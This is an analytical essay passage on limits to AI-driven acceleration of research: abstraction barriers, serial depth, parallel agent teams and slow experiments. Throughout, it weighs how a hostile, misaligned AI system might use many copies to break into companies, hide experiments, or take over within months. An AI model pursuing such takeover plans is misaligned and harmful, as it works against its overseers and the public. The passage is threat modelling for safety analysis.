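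Swanson's method is to find one literature that links A to B and another that links B to C, then propose a link between A and C. A language model has been trained on both literatures, so it should be well placed to make such discoveries. Google's AI co-scientist, in which several agents propose hypotheses and rank them in tournaments, comes fairly close to automating this method. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes using it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of the drugs it suggested inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. That is promising, but many drugs that work on cells in a dish later fail in patients.

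The effect on science as a whole is less encouraging. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites research on scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which may draw scientists towards well-explored subjects. One exception is that basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown until AlphaFold2 predicted them.

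These figures describe how people use AI, so they partly reflect people's incentives. In Bazzichi and colleagues' economic model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps competitors, who can replace an invention before it has paid for itself. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore prefer safer, incremental work. A hostile AI system wouldn't depend on patents or profits in the same way, but it would still face the problem that distant combinations usually fail. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that unfamiliar combinations produce less useful inventions on average, but with more variation, so they lead to both more failures and more breakthroughs. Breadth is therefore most valuable to someone who can test many ideas without using many resources.

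### The abstraction barrier

Swanson's discovery used concepts that both literatures already had, but some discoveries need a concept that nobody has yet. Genewein and colleagues use the term "abstraction barrier" for the hypothesis that an AI system trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't go beyond them. Alexander Lerchner, one of those colleagues, formulated the hypothesis and argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because this requires an agent that has experience of the world and can connect symbols to physical reality.

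Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models have these concepts because people developed them and wrote them down. On this view, AI systems do well on tests because they have mastered what people already understand, and their rapid progress may slow once they have to go beyond that.

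*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a similar argument by distinguishing three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in a proof. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a new explanation for observations. Einstein had too few observations to arrive at general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that language models could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't have come up with the assumptions themselves.

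The thought experiment is weaker than it seems, because no scholar before Newton could have reached general relativity by reading either. Getting there from Newton's laws took more than two centuries, new instruments, new mathematics and the work of many people. A fair comparison would give the AI system the same instruments and the same opportunity to build on its own results. Whether a hostile system could have invented calculus would also matter little, because it would start with everything people have published so far.

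### Models that know only the past

Researchers have begun trying versions of the experiment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists of the time. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the thought, and most of its answers merely imitated the language of old physics.

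A negative result from such a small model is weak evidence about larger ones. Hla's model has 3.29 billion weights, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost 500 times as many. Talkie, which was trained on English texts published before 1930, is one of the largest models of this kind. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). The writer Robin Sloan asked Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to the logic of George Boole. Claude Shannon made this connection in 1937, and it underlies digital computers. Talkie's answer was no, but Sloan considered the test unfair because nobody had yet trained Talkie to reason at length.

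Larger historical models will be hard to build. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's developers estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, from 2022. Later knowledge also leaks in through misdated documents. The developers found that Talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

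*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights had to decide which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three of the five cases came from the history of science and two were invented. The model chose correctly in 87 percent of trials with the real names, but in only 48 percent when the researchers had replaced them, which is no better than guessing. This drop suggests that the model was relying on memorised answers, although it still identified Einstein's reinterpretation of Lorentz's theory every time with the names replaced. The test used only five cases and a fairly small model, so it supports the barrier but doesn't establish it.

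### What the mathematical results show

Mathematics is the best available check on whether AI systems can go beyond existing concepts, because they have recently done so much of it. The results show that models can do more than repeat what experts already know. Fortnow describes how OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which removed support for the many computer science results that had assumed it.

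It is harder to say whether the systems also formed new concepts. Tao said in March that people prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between two separate areas. The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell which it contains. A new connection would be impressive recombination, which is compatible with the barrier. A new type of mathematics would count against the barrier, although Alpöge's guidance would make it difficult to say how much of the invention was Claude's.

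The unit distance result is easier to judge. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, whom 张 quotes, calls it genuine conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force. He adds that, unlike Einstein's leap, it brought together ideas already in the mathematical literature. This suggests that the barrier is a matter of degree. A system that can produce small abstractions and build on them may eventually reach large ones, but no one has yet shown that this happens.

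AI systems also have two advantages in mathematics that they lack in most other work. People had already stated these problems exactly, often after decades of preparation, and proof-checking software can test whether a system has succeeded. A system can therefore try many approaches and keep only what works. Moreover, Lerchner's argument is about concepts that connect symbols to physical reality, and pure mathematics doesn't need that connection.

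### Sciences that need observation

In the natural sciences, a new idea may be consistent and elegant but still false. Mullainathan and his colleagues trained an AI model on data from many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the data, but instead of finding the law of gravity, it produced a different wrong law for each system. A general-purpose model might do better than this specialised one, but the experiment shows that a system can learn from data without finding the principle behind them.

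In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions and applications, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They find AI discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third. They also observe that the most prominent systems have moved away from theory. Early programs looked for equations, whereas AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast the weather, without giving an explicit law. Chandra and colleagues likewise know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent.

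Even a good new concept would need testing against the world, and Genewein and colleagues expect slow experiments to limit how fast AI systems can make progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accordingly expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development.

The barrier would therefore limit a hostile system most if its plans required unknown science, but many dangerous abilities require only existing knowledge. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control over a computer. Finding them took a great deal of expertise, but no concepts that would be new to a good security researcher.

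## Can many copies do what one faster thinker can?

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, so it can add copies much more easily than it can make each one faster. The large models of late 2026 write 15 to 25 times faster than people speak, while Amodei expects millions of copies. Whether more copies can make up for a lack of speed depends on the work. A thousand copies can read a thousand reports in the time one copy takes to read one, but they can't finish a proof a thousand times sooner if each step uses the result of the previous one.

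### Serial depth

The serial depth of a task is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the previous one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, many of the blank squares can be filled in independently, so several solvers could share the work. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on one another, so the solver has to follow a long chain of reasoning. Many easy puzzles together may need as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra solvers speed up only the easy puzzles.

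Computer scientists call a problem parallel if a practical number of processors can solve it in a number of successive steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a parallel method might handle a million inputs in 20 successive steps, or in 400, which is 20 squared. Problems that can't be solved this way are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some otherwise manageable problems are inherently serial. They hypothesize that these include predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions. To work out where a set of billiard balls will end up, for instance, a computer generally has to go through the collisions in order.

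The hypothesis concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximation. They also note that a language model performs only a fixed number of successive steps in one pass through its network. It can perform more by writing out its reasoning, since each token builds on the earlier ones. On a problem that needs many successive steps, progress is therefore limited by how fast one copy writes, because other copies can't start the later steps until the earlier ones are done.

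Large research programmes face the same constraint. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could build human-level AI, observes that money speeds up research most when there are several promising approaches, because a separate team can try each one. When researchers must solve the sub-problems in order, extra money helps much less.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the effect of serial steps on computer speed in 1967. Suppose a job takes one day, and a share *p* of it can go *s* times faster. The rest of the job still takes 1 − *p* of a day, and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

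*speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise this to 1.67.

The law applies to both extra copies and faster thinking, but *p* differs between them. Copies speed up only the work that a team can divide, while a faster thinker also speeds up reasoning that has to happen in order. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days: 50 days of thinking that a team could divide, 40 days of sequential thinking, and 10 days of waiting for deliveries and test results.

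| Who does the work | Divisible thinking | Sequential thinking | Waiting | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 people | 1 | 40 | 10 | 51 | 2.0 |
| One thinker, 50 times faster | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 50 thinkers, each 50 times faster | 0.02 | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 9.2 |

Fifty people finish in about half the time, while one fast thinker finishes in about an eighth of it. Adding 49 more fast thinkers saves only one more day, because by then nearly all the time is spent waiting. The fast thinker beats the fifty people because 40 of the 90 days of thinking must be done in sequence. If the team could divide all 90 days, 50 ordinary people would finish at the same time as one person who thought 50 times faster.

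Human supervision can be a serial step too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which AI agents handle the routine decisions but people have to make the novel ones. If a tenth of the decisions are novel, the work can't go more than ten times faster, however many agents there are. Liang thinks this is compatible with Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and that it helps explain why Amodei doesn't expect 5 to 10 months. But the model assumes that people decide what the agents should do, and it explicitly leaves out agents that pursue their own goals. A misaligned system wouldn't have to wait for instructions, so this limit wouldn't apply to it.

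### Brooks's law

Amdahl's law assumes that dividing work among a team creates no extra work. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. Growing a team fivefold, from 10 people to 50, increases the number of pairs who might need to talk 27-fold, from 45 to 1,225.

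Copies of an AI model avoid some of these problems. A new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others and can read the project's records in seconds. But somebody still has to divide the work, notice when two copies are doing the same thing, and fit the results together. Faster thinking has an advantage here because it speeds up the team's discussions along with everything else.

### The parallelization exponent

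Economists often measure these losses with the parallelization exponent λ. If a workforce becomes *N* times larger, its research effort grows by a factor of *N* to the power λ. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much effort. At λ = 0.4, 50 times as many researchers produce only 50^0.4, or about 5, times as much. Researchers who each think 50 times faster produce the full 50 times as much, because λ applies only to the number of researchers.

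One can also turn the calculation round and ask how many extra researchers it would take to match a 50-fold gain in speed.

| λ | Effort from 50 times as many researchers | Growth in numbers needed to match 50 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 times | 310 million times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | 18,000 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 680 times |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 270 times |

The value of λ therefore matters a great deal, but nobody knows it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for any value. Other forecasters have suggested typical values of 0.4 or 0.55, and some think λ could be as low as 0.2.

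Very low values of λ have odd consequences. At λ = 0.2, a thousand average engineers would achieve no more than one average engineer who thought four times faster. At 0.4, that engineer would have to think 16 times faster to match them, which still seems too little. But λ = 0.4 also implies that going from 100 engineers to 1,000 is worth only a 2.5-fold gain in speed, which is more believable. The exponent probably falls as a team grows, because a small team can usually find useful work for new members, while a very large one has already taken the obvious jobs. If so, a value that fits today's companies would overestimate what a workforce of millions could achieve.

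Part of the dispute is about what λ should include. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, and a larger workforce has to share that computing power. Some low estimates of λ include the effect of this shortage, while Davidson and Houlden treat it separately. They imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster, while the computing power for experiments stays the same. They assume progress grows only as the square root of research effort when computing power is fixed. Having 30 times as many researchers then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times faster speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5. Together, these changes increase the total amount of thinking 900-fold but speed up progress by a factor of only 15.

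### Slow corporations

Since data are scarce, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and one year. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all world-class, and 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people and so do 50 years of work in one.

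Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much time and staff slows progress at least tenfold, he argues, then a similar gain should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra speed stops helping at just the pace today's researchers happen to work. A civilisation whose researchers thought 50 times more slowly than ours could wrongly make the same claim about its own pace.

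Greenblatt allows for diminishing returns to numbers. SlowCorp has 5 times fewer researchers than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. Treating these as equal steps amounts to assuming that λ is 0.7 for the smaller workforces and 0.3 for the larger. He also assumes that the AI researchers have overcome any lack of variety in how they think. Besides faster thinking, the 50-fold speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some credit for better coordination. Without the factor of three, it is about 17, which is within the range of token speeds measured in late 2026.

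The comparison may be less symmetrical than it looks. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and a week to use them, and today's methods of AI development don't suit those conditions. A company that had always worked that way would have automated far more of its experiments and learned to train models within a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower. AutomatedCorp would also have to adapt, though it would have 50 years of thinking time to do so. The thought experiment makes it hard to believe that speed would bring almost no benefit, but we can't use it to determine whether the gain is 5-fold or 20-fold.

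### Is there a ceiling on useful copies?

If λ is constant, the formula sets no upper limit on the speed of research. Even at λ = 0.2, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, a research institute, considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

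Trammell also points out that two identical factories produce twice as many robots as one, but two teams that make the same discovery produce only one discovery. More researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful things at the same time. He concludes that a field can absorb only so much research effort at any moment. That limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work. An accurate factory simulator would raise the limit by letting engineers test many changes at once, and so would better software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

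What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell considers a world in which AI systems do all the research, including research on AI, and distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling never matters, and progress can accelerate as much as standard models predict.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of research effort, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
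- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the ceiling has, which would explain why economists haven't needed to measure the ceiling. AI copies are easier to coordinate than people, so he expects the ceiling to jump when they take over research. There would still be a limit after a large jump, and a hostile system that had to win within months would have little time to raise it further.

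Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and when they all overlook the same solution, adding more copies doesn't help. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, "a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer" to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation for now. He expects it to change eventually, because neural networks can be altered much more freely than brains, so developers could make AI teams more varied than human ones.

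### A hundred agents on one problem

Trammell suggested giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when the extra agents stop helping. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026), giving up to 100 agents the same task for 12 hours. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for AI chips, translating a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form and attacking a web browser. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

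When the agents worked independently, 20 of them already achieved between 60 and 94 percent of the gain that about 100 brought. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent attempts will score about

*μ + σ × √(2 ln N)*

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. The best of 100 attempts scores about 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of Amodei's 50 million scores about 6, so the extra 49,999,900 copies add only about as much as the first hundred did.

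The formula underestimates the value of large numbers of copies when success is rare but a single success is enough. If each attempt to find a security flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 100 independent copies making one attempt each will almost certainly fail, while 50 million will find the flaw about 50 times. Extra copies help only if each has its own small chance of success, so they won't help with a flaw that the model can't recognise.

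Cooperation helped more than extra attempts. Wang and colleagues also put the agents into teams of ten that shared an online forum. The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27 percent on average. The gain was largest on the proof-translation task, where the best independent agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Teams also kept improving for longer as the number of agents grew, and they were better at attacking the browser. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may understate what a group can do.

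When the researchers enlarged a team from 64 agents to 100, its score fell on all four tasks where they tried this, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. In forum posts, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and they quickly copied whichever solution was ahead. This may explain why the large team did worse, since copying spreads good ideas in a small team but leaves everyone in a large team working on the same one. Appointing a manager lowered performance further on the three tasks for which the researchers report results, because the other agents had to wait for it.

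These results come from only one to five runs at each large team size, and members of the largest teams could see only part of what their teammates had posted on the forum. Better software might therefore raise the limit, as Trammell would expect. The experiments also depended on a program that could pick out the best attempt, which a system choosing between a hundred plans for taking over a government would not have.

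### More agents or more time?

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured how performance changed with both the number of AI agents and the time they had. The agents entered 30 past machine-learning competitions for people. Each agent had its own chip for training models and could build on the others' solutions through a shared database. After 24 hours, a single agent outranked 56.8 percent of the human entrants on average, four agents outranked 71.2 percent and eight outranked 71.8 percent. After 72 hours, the figures were 63.5, 76.5 and 76.0 percent. Increasing the number of agents from one to four helped a great deal, but adding four more made no clear difference.

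Sharing mattered here too. Eight agents that worked without the database improved quickly at first but then levelled off at the score that a single agent eventually reached. The researchers fitted the results of the sharing agents with a formula for the average rank *P* of *N* agents after *t* hours:

*P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)*

With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives a rank of about 74 for eight agents after 24 hours. Ten times as many agents would raise this to 82, and ten times as many hours would raise it to 81. In the formula, multiplying the agents helps about as much as multiplying the hours, and both have sharply diminishing returns. But the researchers tested no more than eight agents, and the formula they chose has diminishing returns built in.

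One of their results doesn't fit the λ model. Eight agents working for three hours outranked 59.9 percent of entrants, while one agent working for 24 hours outranked 56.8 percent. Both used 24 hours of chip time. With λ below 1, the single agent should have done better, because it had eight times as long and nothing to coordinate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a lone agent tends to get stuck refining one kind of solution, while several agents explore different ones.

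Other experiments found the same problem with long runs. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent scored 52.0 on average after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Having two agents work together for 6 hours instead added 5.4 points. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), the best score of four independent agents on one programming task rose by only 1.2 percent in the second half of their run. Agents that could communicate also levelled off. On another task, a team that periodically discarded its accumulated work sessions finished 15 percent ahead of independent agents. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked on different aspects of training a language model and found seven improvements in 93 experiments. A single agent found none in 100, but the teams' final model was only about half a percent better.

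The λ model is based on the assumption that a worker with more time keeps making progress. People usually do, but current agents tend to level off, as METR also found. An agent that thought twice as fast would do 12 hours of thinking in 6, but on Wang and colleagues' task it would gain less than a point. For agents like these, a few more copies help more than higher speed. That would change if developers found a way for agents to keep learning during a long task.

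### Speed and numbers together

Compared with a company of 5,000 researchers, Amodei's country has 10,000 times as many minds and, at the lower end of his range, ten times the speed. The extra minds would multiply research effort by 40 at λ = 0.4 and by about 6 at λ = 0.2. With the extra speed, the total would be between 60 and 400 times the research effort. That is a large lead, though far below the 100,000-fold difference in hours of thinking. If Trammell is right about the ceiling, even the lower figure could be too high for any single problem.

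A hostile system could put its copies to work on many problems at once. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl based on the observation that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs instead of finishing the same job sooner. Breaking into a thousand companies is a thousand largely separate jobs. If each takes 10 hours, a thousand copies finish in 10 hours, while one copy that is ten times faster needs 1,000 hours. The same applies to writing to a million people or searching many programs for flaws. Having many copies is most dangerous in this kind of work, and today's models are already fast enough for it.

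Speed matters more when the system has to react to opponents. If defenders discover an intrusion, the attacker must work out what they know, choose a response and carry it out before they act. Even a thousand copies can't carry out the response before working out what the defenders know. The advantage of speed is still limited, because a system that responds in a minute already beats a committee that meets once a day, and responding in a second would hardly improve its position.

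Faster thinking doesn't shorten a wait either. In the invented project, the 50 fast thinkers spend 10 of their 10.8 days waiting, so doubling their speed again would save less than half a day. Extra copies can sometimes help where speed can't, if they have equipment to work with. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes AI agents that taught robots new skills by trial and error, with one robot for each agent. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method, because the pairs could test different ideas at once. Without more robots, the extra agents would have had to wait their turn.

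## How far do experiments and physical processes hold back a fast thinker?

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Wired's founding executive editor Kevin Kelly argued that not much would change on the day after a superintelligence appeared. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI system takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories that make protein fragments. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism".

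Kelly argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading every published paper, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells, which run at normal speed. Kelly expected a superintelligence to speed up science considerably, but not to produce instant discoveries.

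One step of the scenario has since come close to happening. By 2020, AlphaFold2 could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins, a task that depended mainly on computation once biologists had measured enough examples. No one has yet built the self-assembling machine that the scenario describes.

Experiments are a typical physical bottleneck because faster thinking does not shorten them. Suppose a team spends 60 percent of a project thinking and 40 percent waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, thinking 100 times faster would speed up the project by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/100), or about 2.5. Thinking only ten times faster would already give a factor of 2.2. Halving the waiting time as well would raise the faster team's factor from 2.5 to 4.9, far more than any further gain in thinking speed could. How much a fast thinker can speed up such a project therefore depends largely on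 whether intelligence can also reduce the waiting.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts much of the objection, even for his country of geniuses. He compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use once the planes run out. He lists five things that could run out or get in the way in the same manner:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
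- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them much better than people and computers do today.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

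Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around all of these limits over time except physical laws, which are absolute. For instance, it might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. The limits would therefore be tightest at the start, which matters for a hostile system that has to act within months. Such a system would ignore the rules for clinical trials, but it would have to hide its experiments or persuade people to run them.

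Amodei's forecast of up to a century of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years reflects these limits. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year. Both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration, but the second leaves much less time for successive rounds of experiments. A line of research that needs ten rounds of six months each takes five years. Laboratories can pursue many other lines at the same time, so total progress can be very large, but no result that depends on the tenth round can arrive in the first year.

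### A model of discovery

A researcher at the drug company Pfizer has put the objection into mathematical form. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes an agent that chooses which hypothesis to test next from a large pool. A share *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress. With probability *β* the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random, so *β* measures its intelligence. The chance that it picks a productive hypothesis is

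*π = β + (1 − β) × r*

Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it. An agent with intelligence *β₁* therefore makes progress faster than one with intelligence *β₂* by a factor of

*M = (β₁ + (1 − β₁) × r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂) × r)*

Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a *β* of 0.9 and a regular agent 0.1. If half the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent picks a productive one 95 percent of the time and the regular agent 55 percent, a ratio of only 1.7. If one in twenty is productive, the rates are 90.5 and 14.5 percent, a ratio of 6.2. The ratio rises toward a limit of 9 (0.9/0.1) as productive hypotheses become rarer.

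Luuk also simulated the search. The agents worked through a mix of 100 real hypotheses and up to 900 useless ones, and they could test some of the real ones only after confirming others. Each test took one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 units in the physical ones. Two settings added long delays for approval at ten important steps. The table gives the average time an agent needed to make every discovery available to it.

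| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Little knowledge, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Little knowledge, digital tests, approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
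| Little knowledge, physical tests, approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical setting without approval delays, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This gap illustrates the objection but isn't evidence for it, because Luuk set physical tests to take 100 times longer. The hypotheses also affected one another more in the physical setting, which may explain some of the difference.

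Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a superintelligence to get far ahead within days. In the first two settings, adding useless hypotheses raised the gain from 1.8 to 7.5 by slowing down the regular agent, while the superintelligent agent took about as long as before. A large gain therefore requires a difficult search, which in the physical sciences usually involves slow tests.

This is a good argument against sudden leaps in physical technology, but it is less reassuring about a contest that lasts years. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would finish in about ten months, while the regular agent would need more than seven years.

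### Can intelligence make the tests better?

The ceiling of 9 depends on the *β* of 0.1 that Luuk chose for the regular agent. With a *β* of 0.009, the ceiling rises to 100 and the simulated gain reaches 55. No one has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. The model also leaves out the time an agent spends thinking, so its agents think infinitely fast and differ only in how well they choose.

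Luuk acknowledges that the strongest assumption is the fixed length of a test. An intelligent agent might design a test that settles several questions at once. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works and nobody knows which. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. Another chemist mixes half the compounds together, tests the mixture to learn which half contains the right one, and repeats this with that half, which takes about ten tests in total. Neither chemist is any better at guessing, so both have a *β* of zero and Luuk's formula predicts no gain, yet the second needs 50 times fewer tests. The method works only if mixing the compounds doesn't hide or spoil the effect.

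Luuk replies that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, which the ceiling already accounts for. But in the chemists' case, the factor grows with the number of compounds. With a million compounds, the first chemist would need about 500,000 tests and the second about 20.

Better ideas can also be quicker to test. Amodei points out that many clinical trials are slow because most new drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

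An intelligent agent could also invent faster methods. Luuk correctly answers that somebody has to test a new method too, but they only have to do so once. If a laboratory spends three months checking a method that cuts each test from a month to a day, it can finish 20 successive tests in under four months instead of 20 months. Luuk accepts that better instruments could have this effect and that the model leaves it out.

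Finally, the simulated agents run one test at a time. With enough laboratories, an agent could test all the independent hypotheses at once, and the total time would depend only on how many tests had to be done one after another. Luuk notes that so many experiments would take money and permission, which a hostile system may not have. The specific ceiling therefore comes from the model's assumptions. There is better reason to believe in a minimum time, because some tests have to follow others and each takes a while, but an intelligent agent may be able to reduce it a great deal.

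### Limits on prediction

An AI system that could predict the results of experiments wouldn't have to run them. In a chaotic system, however, small errors grow exponentially, and even very large improvements in measurement add little to how far ahead anyone can see. Suppose errors double every day. An initial error *e* then grows to *e* × 2^*t* after *t* days. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to *E*, the forecast is useful for

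*t = log₂(E / e)* days.

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a forecaster who knows an object's position to within a metre and can tolerate an error of 1,000 kilometres can predict its position about 20 days ahead. Measuring the position to within a millimetre adds only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. A further thousandfold improvement would add another ten. Amodei says that computing power also has to grow enormously to extend a forecast slightly. Genewein and colleagues count the limited precision of measurements among the fundamental limits on superintelligence. They add that it may be impossible to simulate weather, organisms, economies or societies precisely enough to replace experiments.

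Some features of a chaotic system can be predicted far in advance. A meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January. People can also manage a chaotic system without long-range forecasts. A sailor can't predict every gust but can adjust the sails as the wind changes. If an AI system can take new measurements and respond every hour, it only needs to forecast the next hour, and its speed becomes an advantage. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on a long sequence of exact events, but much less of one to a plan that the system can revise along the way.

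### Getting more from experiments

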